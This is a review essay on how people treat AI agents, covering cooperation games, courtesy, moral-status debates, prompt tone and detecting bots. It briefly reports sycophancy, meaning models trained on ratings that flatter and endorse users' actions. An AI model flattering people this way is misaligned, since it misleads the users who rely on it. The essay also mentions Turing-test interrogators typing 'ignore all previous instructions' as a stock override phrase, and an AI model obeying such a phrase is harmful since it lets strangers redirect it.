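Economic games test whether people will give up money for a partner's benefit. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) uses the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Trust game, the first player can end the game, which gives each player 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both of them 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time, and each can gain by betraying a partner who cooperates.

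Researchers compared 600 people in Japan with 604 people from an earlier study in the United States. Each participant played one game for real money, either with another person or with an AI agent that the researchers said was being developed to reason like a human. Americans cooperated significantly less with the AI agent than with a person. They felt bad about exploiting a human who had cooperated, but not about exploiting a machine.

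The earlier American study found that people expected AI agents to be about as cooperative as humans, so fear of being cheated doesn't explain why people give them less. Many took advantage of the cooperation they expected, a behavior researchers call algorithm exploitation.

Participants in Japan cooperated equally with people and machines, and felt the same about exploiting either. Karpus and colleagues had predicted some exploitation of algorithms there too. They mention Japan's tradition of seeing spirits in objects as a possible influence, but they compared participants only by country of residence, so the cause is unknown. Both sets of data also predate ChatGPT. The result suggests that Americans' lower cooperation with machines is not a fixed feature of human psychology, and members of an international forum may treat AI agents quite differently from one another.

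How much less people give machines can also depend on details that don't predict an agent's behavior, such as a gender label. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025), 402 people played the Prisoner's Dilemma with partners labeled as human or AI and given a gender. Participants exploited AI agents labeled female more than humans labeled female, and distrusted AI agents labeled male more than humans labeled male.

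### When the label makes no difference

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, found no such difference in groups. Three people and a computer program played ten rounds of a game. In each round, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put in a shared pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.5 and split it equally among the four players. Each token in the pot gave the group 1.5 tokens but returned only 0.375 to the player who contributed it, so selfish players would contribute nothing.

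The researchers introduced the program as a human to some groups and as an AI to others. Among 236 participants, average contributions differed by 0.4 tokens between the two labels, and a statistical test ruled out a difference of more than 5 tokens in either direction. Participants' contributions depended mainly on what they and the rest of their group had given in the previous round.

An earlier version of the paper, from January 2026, was subtitled "Behaviour, not identity, drives cooperation in mixed-agent groups". But the program's behaviour made no significant difference either. People gave about as much when it contributed everything as when it contributed nothing. They saw only the group's total, so they could not tell how much each member had given. The revised paper limits its conclusion to groups with anonymous, combined feedback.

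The group's make-up also matters, because anyone who held back tokens to spite the AI would have withheld them from two people as well. Mutzner and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Makovi and colleagues, who found a "machine penalty" when participants believed all their partners were machines.

The game therefore resembles a shared resource that many anonymous contributors maintain. In a forum thread, by contrast, every message appears under an account's name and members can choose whom to thank.

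### How a discount can exist alongside automatic politeness

People can be automatically polite to machines and still be less polite to them than to people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate a computer's work 5 on average when they answer elsewhere, 6 when that computer asks them directly, and 8 when a person who did the same work asks. They are polite to the computer, since 6 is higher than 5, but less polite than they would be to a person, since 6 is lower than 8.

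One theory that Zhou and colleagues discuss, the Threshold Model of Social Influence, holds that people's automatic reactions are the same toward agents and humans, while their deliberate reactions are stronger when they believe they are with a human. This fits part of the meta-analysis, since people adapted to agents as readily as to humans but shared less with them. However, deciding to trust a partner or to disclose a secret is usually deliberate too, and neither trust nor disclosure was clearly lower with agents.

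Who benefits may explain the pattern. Trusting a capable partner benefits the person who trusts, while giving away money benefits only the partner. Zhou and colleagues similarly conclude that people grant agents as much instrumental value as they grant humans, but less value in their own right. Oda and colleagues cite a consistent result from a trust game, in which people felt weaker gratitude, anger, pride and guilt about a bot's investment decisions than about a person's.

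If this holds in online communities, members will run an agent's code about as readily as a person's, but will be less willing to spend an evening teaching it. That could be a poor way to manage risk, since running unchecked code can do far more damage than being kind to an agent that doesn't deserve it. To find out whether members behave this way, researchers would need to measure both courtesy toward and reliance on the same agents in a real community.

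### When the discount is misplaced

Giving a machine less than a person is not always a mistake. Someone who doesn't thank a script for handing out awards probably deprives nobody of anything. Rating AI empathy lower can also be reasonable. In Zhao's replication, the AI label didn't significantly change how well people thought the writer understood them, but it lowered their ratings of how much the writer shared their feelings and cared. If people value a reply partly because someone cared enough to write it, the same words from a language model may be worth less to them.

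Giving machines less hurts people when they pass over an agent that would have served them better. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, studied this with 675 people, most of them in small societies that mixed humans with bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In each round, a selector had 10 points and could send one question to each of two candidates. The selector then either kept the points or gave them to one candidate, in which case they tripled to 30 and the candidate returned an amount chosen beforehand.

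In the first study, the bots planned to return 19.1 points on average, and the humans in the same societies 11.4. The bots' messages were also more than twice as long, which gave selectors a clue for telling bots from humans. But nobody had told them that bots were present, and they chose humans 53% of the time, which is not significantly different from chance. They underestimated the bots' returns by 5.4 points. Over time they also began to overestimate the humans' returns, apparently because they attributed the bots' generosity to them.

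In the second study, the researchers told everyone that some candidates might be bots, and they marked the bots for half of the groups. In those groups, selectors at first avoided the bots, choosing humans 59% of the time in the first two rounds. But they learned from the results and chose humans only 42% of the time in the last five rounds. They lost 2.7 points per round through poor choices, compared with 3.9 in groups without marks. *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, a longer paper by the same team with 975 participants, reports the same reversal.

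Selectors misplaced their trust when they avoided bots in the early rounds, although they had no evidence yet of how bots behaved. Continuing to avoid them after several rounds of good returns would have been less reasonable. However, these bots were all generous and did not change their behaviour. Selectors met different partners each round, so they learned about bots as a class. In a community with both honest and malicious agents, learning this way could lead members to trust a malicious agent because the previous ten agents were helpful. A record of each account's behaviour would be a better guide.

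Exploiting an agent can also hurt the person behind it. Karpus and colleagues give the example of a cyclist in busy traffic who always pushes ahead of somebody else's automated vehicle because it will yield, making its passengers late. Similarly, a maintainer who uses an agent's bug fix without giving credit might be taking advantage of a developer who spent a weekend setting up the agent.

People suspected of using AI can also lose out. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, describes research in which people became less trusting, fair and cooperative when they knew that an AI was making their partner's decisions, but behaved normally when they were unsure. Suspicion alone may matter more for emotional support. Rubin and colleagues found that participants considered replies attributed to a human less empathic and supportive if they believed an AI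 had helped write them. Zhao's smaller study found a weaker link in the same direction, which could be due to chance. If the effect is real, a volunteer's message may comfort a stranger in distress less when it reads so smoothly that the stranger suspects AI help.

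## The view that people should stay courteous to agents

People can believe that an AI agent feels nothing and still think that others should be polite to it. Defenders of courtesy argue that it spares people who are mistaken for machines from rudeness, and that it may keep people in the habit of treating one another well. They also argue that an agent might have moral status, meaning that its interests would matter for their own sake, and that polite requests might get better answers. These reasons are independent of one another, but none of them is a reason to believe what an agent says.

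### People mistaken for machines

Forum members sometimes mistake a person for a bot, and an insult meant for a program then hurts somebody. Civil wording takes so little effort that even a small chance of this can justify it. Suppose the harm to a person from an insult outweighs the effort of a civil reply by 50 to 1 (an invented figure). Civility is then worth the effort on average whenever the chance that the account belongs to a person is above 1 in 50.

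This argument doesn't depend on a theory about habits or machine minds, so it is hard to dispute wherever members can't tell who is writing. It is weaker for an account with a reliable automation label, though the agent's operator may still read the replies. It also justifies only courtesy that takes little effort, such as a brief polite refusal, and not an hour spent explaining a rejected change.

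### How habits might carry over

The argument from habit applies even when everyone knows that the agent is an agent. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, use "norm leakage" to describe the danger that people will pick up ways of communicating in conversations with AI and then use them on other people. This would reverse the effect Reeves and Nass had described, in which people carry manners from human conversation over to computers.

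A chatbot answers a bare command as readily as a polite request, so users can save time by leaving out the "please", the explanation and the apology. A colleague might respond coldly to the same bluntness. With repetition, the short way of asking becomes a habit.

Model training can strengthen the habit. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of answers, and raters tend to prefer agreeable answers. This leads to sycophancy, or unearned flattery and deference. Gu and colleagues cite research in which 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Users who are curt or self-serving therefore get little pushback.

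The habit then carries over because a conversation with a chatbot resembles one with a person in its turn-taking and apparent understanding. A user accustomed to capable help without objections may be irritated when a colleague objects. Gu and colleagues cite research on other habits to support this carryover, such as the finding that people who recycle at work are more likely to recycle at home. That example is weak, since some people may recycle in both places because they care about recycling.

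Gu and colleagues place much of the responsibility on developers, proposing systems that stay respectful without flattery and calmly object to demeaning requests. They do not argue that machines deserve politeness.

Some evidence suggests that people become less polite to AI as they use it. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that Lazebnik and colleagues ran with 1,684 people in mid-2024. Participants' politeness fell faster over a session with an AI than over one with a person, and a human-like avatar slowed the fall. The experiment used a single unnamed model, so the pattern may differ with other systems.

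An agent's politeness may not stop the decline. Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026), in *Talking Past the Machine*, compared 15,881 conversations with ChatGPT and 10,784 between people. When people talked to each other, they tended to match vocabulary, style and tone more closely after softening phrases such as hedges and thanks. When ChatGPT used such phrases, the matching tended to weaken. Some of the difference could be because the ChatGPT users were addressing an assistant, while the human pairs were chatting as equals.

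Being less polite to an agent is not in itself harmful. Someone who drops "please" by the tenth request may only be saving time, as people do with close colleagues. Some code reviewers say they are blunter with AI work, but that alone doesn't show that they have become blunter with people. The case for norm leakage, in which habits formed with agents carry over to people, depends on experiments that test how people treat each other after they interact with a machine.

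### Harsher judgments after a few minutes with an AI

*People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024) reports two such experiments with 1,261 people in total. Each participant spent two and a half minutes thinking up a funny photo caption with a partner. The researchers told some participants that the partner was an AI and others that it was a person called Alex, but everyone worked with GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Participants then rated a caption supposedly written by someone else, "Taylor", on a scale from 1 to 10.

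People who thought they had worked with an AI gave Taylor lower ratings (*d* = 0.24). Like Hedges' *g*, *d* measures a gap relative to the typical spread of scores. If ratings follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.24 means that the average person in the AI group was harsher than about 59% of the other group, compared with 50% if there were no difference. If ratings typically varied by two points around the average, the gap would be about half a point. Nobody would notice this in a single conversation, but it could matter in a community whose members judge one another's work every day.

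In the second experiment, the gap was nearly as large (*d* = 0.21) when participants knew that Taylor would never see the rating. The gap also didn't depend on how much experience participants had with AI. A separate group of 946 people found the captions from the two conditions equally funny, so better captions from one kind of partner can't explain the result.

The researchers also had GPT-4 score what participants wrote to their partners. Participants were less warm and considerably more demanding toward the supposed AI, but not significantly less polite. A message such as "Please write five more" is both polite and demanding, so politeness alone may do little to prevent the effect.

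Tey and colleagues had no group that worked alone, so the gap they found could have arisen because a few friendly minutes with "Alex" made people kinder, rather than because the AI made anyone harsher. In that case, the result wouldn't mean that AI damages people's manners.

### Cooperation after a selfish bot

Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, tested cooperation with 4,171 people. Participants played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner that the researchers described as either a bot or a human. In both cases, a simple program made the partner's choices. It always cooperated, always betrayed the participant, chose at random, or copied the participant's previous move (tit for tat). Participants then played ten rounds with a real person they had not met.

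People who had played with a supposed bot cooperated less with the new person than people who had played with a supposed human. Their odds of cooperating were 0.48 times as high in the first experiment and 0.74 times as high in the second. If someone would otherwise cooperate half the time, an odds ratio of 0.74 lowers that to about 43%.

The second experiment is more reliable. In the first, participants who had faced a bot were also more likely to suspect that their next partner was not real. Harrell and Traeger had paired people who had just had the same experience, so two players who had both faced a selfish bot might have behaved badly enough to mistake each other for bots. The second experiment paired people at random, which removed the overall difference in suspicion, and the drop in cooperation shrank but did not disappear. Part of the drop was associated with lower empathy, since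 participants felt less empathy for a bot partner even before the game began.

The first partner's behaviour also affected how people treated the next one. In the second experiment, people whose partner had always betrayed them began the new game normally, but by the fourth round they were cooperating less than people whose partner had played at random. A partner who played tit for tat had the opposite effect, at first multiplying the odds of cooperating with the next person by 1.93, but this effect was gone by the fifth round. The effects were about the same whether the first partner was presented as a bot or a human.

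Because the two influences were independent, their odds ratios can be multiplied. Someone who had played a tit-for-tat bot would have about 1.4 times the odds of cooperating (0.74 × 1.93) compared with someone who had played a supposed human choosing at random. A well-behaved bot can therefore leave people more cooperative than an erratic person would, at least for a few rounds. This suggests that how agents behave may matter to a community at least as much as the fact that they are agents.

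### Unfair machines and human-like ones

Zhang, Kyung and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced indifference*, tested whether unfair treatment by an AI affects people's willingness to punish wrongdoers. An AI or a human first gave each participant an unfair share of money or tasks. The participant could then give up some of their own reward to punish a different person who had acted selfishly. In the first experiment, with 499 people, 12% chose to punish after unfair treatment by an AI, compared with 19% after unfair treatment by a human.

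The gap also appeared in versions run a year before ChatGPT's release (78% against 88%) and a year after it (74% against 84%), and in the final experiment, which had 1,004 people and real stakes (64% against 77%). Punishment was far more common in these later versions, probably because the same choice now also rewarded a fair player. Combining the two makes it harder to tell whether unfair AI weakens people's wish to punish or their wish to reward fairness.

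Zhang and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that people blame an AI less than a human for the same unfairness, and so have less desire to punish injustice. But Harrell and Traeger point out that no participants dealt with a fair or neutral AI. The gap may exist because an unfair human made people more eager to punish, rather than because an unfair AI made them indifferent.

In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) studied how people react when a machine seems to have feelings. They showed 195 people a video of the same robot either dancing or doing parkour. Those who watched it dance saw more of a mind in it and were more willing (3.0 against 2.6 on a seven-point scale) to support poor treatment of workers, such as replacing factory meals with shakes or housing staff in tiny capsule rooms.

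Kim and McGill argue that this happens because people include a human-like machine in their idea of what a human is, but still credit it with less of a mind than a person has, which lowers their view of humans. A second study, with 451 people, supports this. As in the first study, watching the dance led people to see others as less human. The effect reversed when the description also gave the robot X-ray and thermal vision, which set it clearly apart from people. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025) therefore advises companies to stress how AI differs from humans.

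This finding complicates the case for courtesy. If thanking and comforting an agent encourages people to see a mind in it, courtesy might slightly lower their view of other people. This is a guess, because Kim and McGill varied the machine and did not measure courtesy toward it. People can also be polite out of habit without seeing a mind in the machine.

### What would show that bluntness is harmless

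The researchers in these experiments never asked people to be rude or courteous to a machine. Tey and colleagues changed only what people believed about their partner. Harrell and Traeger changed that belief and the partner's cooperation, Zhang and colleagues changed who was unfair, and Kim and McGill changed how human a machine seemed. Together, the experiments make it likely that contact with machines can affect how people treat one another soon afterwards. They don't establish that bluntness is the cause or that courtesy would help.

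These studies also don't show a lasting effect, because they measured people's behaviour within the same session. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how long the effects last. They cite a four-week study in which heavier users of a chatbot socialised less with real people, but the study had no group without a chatbot, and lonely people may use chatbots more. Gu and colleagues also accept that some people may keep how they treat machines separate from how they treat people, and that messaging apps had already made communication more abrupt.

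*Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* is more sceptical. It argues that insults do not hurt an AI assistant, so abusing one is a problem mainly if it leads people to abuse others or encourages a sexist culture. That depends on how well people distinguish humans from machines. A driver who swears at a broken-down car is unlikely to start swearing at passengers, but a chatbot resembles a person much more than a car does because it replies.

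Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning members of a community to three groups for several weeks. One group would be asked to give an agent bare commands, and another to write to it as they would to a colleague. The third would not use the agent, so that researchers could tell whether bluntness made people worse or courtesy made them better. Judges who did not know which group each member was in would then rate how members wrote to other people.

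A statistically insignificant difference would not prove that bluntness is harmless, since small studies often miss small effects. The researchers would have to choose the smallest harm that matters and show that the real effect is below it. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a harm of *d* = 0.1, they would need about 1,200 people in each group, assuming that bluntness truly has no effect. A clear result would be good evidence about adults who know they are writing to an agent. Children would need a separate study because they are still learning manners.

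### If an agent has moral status

Such an experiment could not settle whether insults harm the agent itself. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acted on that possibility by announcing a ban on persistent, pointless abuse of its models, as Shanklin reported in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'* (2026). The rule took effect on 12 November. It came as the company was examining whether AI systems could have interests that deserve moral consideration, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026).

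Anthropic's rule requires much less than courtesy. It covers users who "repeatedly act cruelly toward our models, with no discernible purpose" (Anthropic, quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*). Users may still express frustration, push back or run research on the models. According to Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, the main penalty is that Claude can end the conversation, and the policy doesn't explicitly mention banning users. A maintainer who closes an agent's pull request with "Wrong, tests fail" would be well within the rule.

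Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, rejects the premise, arguing that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer, as Business Standard reported in October 2026 in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he had called protecting the welfare of models "very dangerous". He argues that telling models in training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control.

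Suleyman and Anthropic disagree about the risks of caution as well as the chance that a model can suffer. If caution had no downside, even a tiny chance of suffering would be a reason to avoid cruelty, but Suleyman argues that caution could lead people to lose control of the technology. That danger comes from what developers teach their models. A forum member who writes politely to an agent is not training it to value its own welfare, so the objection is much stronger against company policy than against ordinary manners.

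The possibility that agents have moral status is also a better reason not to torment them for fun than to thank them. Sustained cruelty would plausibly harm a system that can suffer, but nobody knows whether such a system would gain anything from being thanked, so for now the case for thanking agents is weak.

### Whether politeness gets better answers

People who doubt that machines have feelings may still say "please" because they think it gets better answers. Early studies disagreed about whether it does. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) put 50 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o in five tones. The model got 80.8% right when the wording was very polite and 84.8% when it was very rude, a difference of only two questions.

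In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested three models on 1,446 questions. Very rude wording lowered two models' accuracy on some humanities subjects, but most of the differences were no longer statistically significant when the researchers pooled the subjects.

In July 2026 Kumar and Dobariya published a larger test of their own, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*. They gave four models 570 questions in seven tones, from flattery to threats, and repeated the test ten times. No model's accuracy varied by more than three percentage points, but the length of the answers varied much more. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, wrote about 80% more in reply to polite wording than to neutral, and was slightly less accurate.

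The prompts differed in their instructions as well as their tone, so manners may not be the cause. The polite prompt included an instruction to consider the question carefully, the neutral one an instruction to answer with a single letter, and the rude one a ban on any extra text. A model that follows instructions would write more in reply to the polite prompt even if tone had no effect on it.

Mehta and colleagues collected 22,500 responses from five models in English, Hindi and Spanish. They report that politeness improved quality by up to 11%, but that figure comes from one model in English and reflects the tone of the earlier conversation. For the request itself, plain commands scored best in English on average across the models, and only Claude did best with friendly politeness. In Spanish, all five models did best with a rude challenge like "Seriously? You don't already know?" In Hindi,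 the best tone depended on the model.

Software scored these responses on qualities such as coherence and readability but did not check whether they were correct. None of the four tests included the leading models of late 2026 or an agent doing a long task in a community. On this evidence, clarity matters more than politeness, and someone who wants better answers has no general reason to be polite or rude.

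### The energy cost of thanks

A separate "thank you" uses energy because the model processes the conversation and writes a reply. *Small Talk, Big Impact* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2026) measured this energy use for 10,000 conversations that ended in thanks. The average reply used 0.245 watt-hours, enough to run a 5-watt LED bulb for nearly three minutes. A million such replies would use 245 kilowatt-hours.

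These figures come from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model that handled one conversation at a time on a single graphics processor. Commercial services save energy by handling many requests together, but they often use larger models, which need more energy. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how much energy a leading model uses for a reply.

A model uses most of the energy to write its reply and very little to read the thanks. Adding "thank you" to a message the user was already going to send would use roughly 0.0002 watt-hours if the reply gets no longer, according to the formula that Delavande and colleagues fitted to their data. That is less than a thousandth of what a separate message would use.

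## Whether people can tell an agent from a person

People can treat a machine less kindly than a person only if they know it is a machine. In most of the experiments that found this difference, the researchers told participants whether their partner was a person or a machine. Community members who don't recognise a covert agent will treat it as they would a person, so this tendency doesn't protect them. If members often fail to recognise agents, the view that people show machines too little kindness applies mainly to labelled agents.

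Accuracy alone doesn't show which mistakes people make. In a forum where 10% of accounts are agents, someone who calls every account human is right 90% of the time but catches no agents. Researchers therefore often report both the hit rate, which is the share of agents that people recognise, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of humans they mistake for agents. If the two rates are equal, people are doing no better than guessing, and *d′*, a measure that combines the rates, is zero. At a *d′* of 1, someone who judges equal numbers of agents and humans and favours neither answer is right about 69% of the time.

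### Live conversation

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing machines by whether they could pass for a person in a text conversation. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran his test with 284 students and paid online participants. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time, usually for about four minutes, then had to pick the person. When the program was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang, interrogators picked it over the real person in 73% of games. They picked Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, in 56%.

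Guessing would give 50%, so interrogators did notice a difference between GPT-4.5 and people, but they misinterpreted it. Without the persona instructions, the two models won only 36% and 38% of games. GPT-4o, also without a persona, won 21%, about as many as ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. People may therefore still find it fairly easy to spot an agent whose operator hasn't tried to disguise it, at least when they can compare it with a real person.

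Giving interrogators more time didn't help much. In a repeat with 205 people and 15-minute conversations, they picked GPT-5 with the persona as the human in 59% of games. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use made a consistent difference to people's accuracy.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested whether Finnish language and culture would help judges tell a model from a person. At the end of 36 games, judges were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. The advantage the researchers had expected did not appear, but 36 games are too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the difference.

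All these judges knew that a machine was present and were trying to find it, whereas forum members are usually busy with something else. The group-chat experiment with hidden AI teammates in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* is closer to a forum, because nobody mentioned AI until the work was over. The 786 participants then labelled each of their two teammates as human, AI or "not sure". They recognised 32% of the agents and mistook 28% of the humans for AI, a *d′* of 0.117 (95% confidence interval −0.007 to 0.257).

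Participants who knew more about AI were no better at telling agents from people. But each participant judged only two teammates, too few to show whether a small number of people are good at it. Participants also rated the agents slightly less human than the people (5.1 against 5.4 out of 7), so they may have sensed a difference without being able to identify the agents correctly.

The agents affected the groups even though people rarely recognised them as AI. *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports from the same experiment that agents instructed to be contrarian made members feel less safe about speaking up and lowered the quality of discussion, while supportive agents improved it. These effects remained after the researchers accounted for how well each participant could spot AI.

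### Posts and comments

Readers of written posts have no conversation to go on. They can take their time, but early studies found that this did not help them. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) asked 4,600 people to judge whether a person or an AI had written profiles for job, dating and home-rental sites. Participants were right 50% to 52% of the time, even when the researchers paid them for correct answers or told them after each profile whether they had been right.

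Researchers at Notre Dame had people and bots discuss politics on a private social network for three rounds of four days each. *AI Among Us* (University of Notre Dame) reports that participants were right about who was a bot 42% of the time. *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024) reports the same score for 1,095 new readers who were later shown posts from those discussions. Bots had written 85% of the replies in the collection, so readers who assumed that most posters were human would tend to score below the 50% expected from random guessing.

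Newer studies find that people have some ability to recognize AI content, though not much. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, showed 203 people real Reddit threads beside imitations by a language model. People picked the real thread 61% of the time, and longer threads did not make the choice significantly easier. *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) found a *d′* of 0.87 for social media posts with text alone, equivalent to being right about two-thirds of the time, and 2.83 for posts that also had images. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), people judged both untouched posts and posts that a model had reworked. Telling the model not to sound like AI did not make its posts harder to spot.

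Surfshark, which sells online protection, ran a game in which players looked for bots in a simulated comment section. The 1,722 players recognised 40% of the AI comments, according to Lrytas' *Žmonės nepastebi 60 proc. DI botų socialiniuose tinkluose* (2026). The company benefits when people worry about bots, and the players chose to take part.

| Study | What people judged | Share from AI | AI recognised | Humans taken for AI |
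|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 with a persona, beside a person | 50% | 27% | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5 with a persona, beside a person | 50% | 41% | 59% |
| *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* | Teammates in a group chat | 44% | 32% | 28% |
| Bouleimen and colleagues | Reddit threads, in pairs | 50% | 61% | 39% |
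| *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* | Single posts | 75% | 43% | 22% |
| Surfshark's game, in Lrytas | Simulated comments | Not given | 40% | Not given |

Where people had to choose between a human and an AI, every missed AI was also a false alarm, so the last two columns add up to 100%. In the other rows, people judged each account separately and leaned towards "human". Many of these models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) found that GPT-5's answers were harder than GPT-4's for people to tell from human ones, so the rates for current agents may be worse.

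### Cues that mislead

The agents in the group chats wrote differently from people. They used fewer small words such as "the" and "of", a more varied vocabulary and a more positive tone. A statistical model that used only the wording and timing of messages identified the agent in 95% of the groups with two humans and one agent, compared with a third expected from guessing. It did just as well without the timing. But the model was trained on agents with similar instructions, so it might not detect an agent that someone else had built.

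Participants suspected that teammates who replied quickly were agents, although agents tended to reply more slowly than people across the whole experiment. They also took a conversational style as a sign of a person, but it was one of the strongest signs of an agent.

Warmth misleads people in a similar way. Participants in the study by Jakesch and colleagues associated warm, genuine-sounding language with human writers. They also took first-person speech and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, though both were about equally common in human and AI profiles. The researchers then used software trained on these judgments to select AI profiles that people were likely to judge human. People judged 66% of the selected profiles to be human, compared with 52% of the profiles that people had written.

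A friendly tone may even suggest that a reply came from a machine. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) compared real replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit with replies by nine open models. Toxicity, meaning insults and other abusive language, was one of the most useful features for telling them apart, because people wrote more of it. Positive emotion and affection also helped. A kind reply is certainly not good evidence of a person, but it is at most a weak sign of a machine, because most of the models were small and an operator can tell an agent to be rude.

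In Surfshark's game, players recognised 50% of hostile bots but only 38% of friendly ones. Friendliness may make bots seem human, or players may have flagged hostile comments whoever wrote them. Without the false-alarm rate for hostile humans, these explanations can't be distinguished. The group-chat experiment, an academic study, tested a similar contrast. In groups with one agent, *d′* was 0.017 for contrarian agents and −0.068 for supportive ones, so neither was detectable. The contrarian agents disagreed without being abusive, so the experiment doesn't show whether open hostility makes an agent easier to detect.

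Some people now take good manners as a sign of AI. Bouleimen and colleagues asked the 58 people who had scored at least 80% how they spotted AI threads. About half mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm, and smaller numbers mentioned formality and politeness. Each had judged only about six pairs, so they may not have been especially skilled. If everyone had the same 61% chance of being right, about 50 of the 203 would have scored that well by luck. In the Turing test, one interrogator who took ELIZA for a person explained, "I don't think AI would be so rude". If this belief spreads, people could start to suspect courteous members of being AI.

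The interrogators who did best in that test typed nonsense or told the other party to ignore all previous instructions. Few people tried this, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. On a forum, a person who receives such a message also learns that somebody doubts they are human.

### Why most accusations can be false

If agents are rare, most of people's accusations can be false even when they detect agents much better than chance. For example, if members of a community of 1,000 accounts flagged 40% of agents and 10% of humans, most flagged accounts would be human if fewer than 200 of the accounts were agents.

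| | 100 accounts are agents | 500 accounts are agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents flagged | 40 | 200 |
| Humans flagged | 90 | 50 |
| Share of accusations that are false | 90/130 = 69% | 50/250 = 20% |
| Agents missed | 60 | 300 |

The members are equally skilled in both columns. Their accusations are more often right in the second only because it has more agents and fewer people. In general, if *b* is the share of accounts that are agents, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of accusations that are false is *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *hb*].

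The invented members are also better at telling agents from people than the participants in the group-chat experiment were. With those participants' hit and false-alarm rates, 89% of accusations would be false if a tenth of accounts were agents, and 47% if half were. A high base rate of AI content can make people's judgment look better than it is. In the LinkedIn study, about 85% of "AI" verdicts were correct, mostly because three-quarters of the posts were AI-altered.

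Suspecting that an account is an agent is therefore a poor reason to be rude to it. In the earlier example, civil wording was worth the effort whenever the chance that the reader was human was above 2%. Even in the community where half the accounts are agents, a flagged account has a 20% chance of belonging to a person.

Suspicion can still be a good reason to check a claim. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones advises people to be much less sure that strangers they meet online are human. People can follow that advice without accusing anyone, and doing so does little harm to a correspondent who is human.

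### The harm to people who are accused

Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023), in *You are a Bot!*, used a language model to find more than nine million English Twitter replies from 2007 to 2022 in which one user accused another of being a bot. The accusations became much more common around 2017. Users mostly called others bots as an insult that denied they were human, and the researchers warn against treating such accusations as evidence that an account is automated. The insult also gives others an excuse to ignore what the accused person said.

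Heated subjects may make mistakes more likely. Surfshark ran the first round of its game with 710 players at a design exhibition. On average, people had written about a third of the comments that players flagged as bots. The share was 24% in a debate about data centres and 39% in one about women's rights. Surfshark gave players two minutes to find ten bots, which probably encouraged hasty accusations, so the difference between subjects is more informative than the overall average.

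*Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (2024) found that the more discussion a post attracts on Reddit's art forums, the more likely somebody is to suspect AI. Accusations came especially fast in forums that ban AI art. Popular posts draw more suspicion partly because more people judge them. If each reader has a 10% chance of wrongly suspecting a human artist, and 20 readers judge independently, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them will.

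A community can become more suspicious with practice. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, followed a Reddit forum for a year as its members pooled their guesses about images and videos. The forum was right 72% of the time on posts that submitters had set as challenges. When it was wrong, it tended to call real media AI-generated, and this tendency grew over the year.

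People can lose work when others suspect them of using AI. Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, showed participants the profiles of invented freelancers, each with a name, a photo and a sample press release. When participants suspected a freelancer of using AI, they rated the writing lower and were less willing to hire that person. However, the researchers did not control which freelancers participants suspected, so some participants may have suspected AI because they already thought the writing was poor.

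There was some evidence that participants suspected men more than women, and freelancers with East Asian names more than those with names such as Brett Larsen. Suspected freelancers fared no worse in one group than in another, but groups suspected more often will still lose more work overall.

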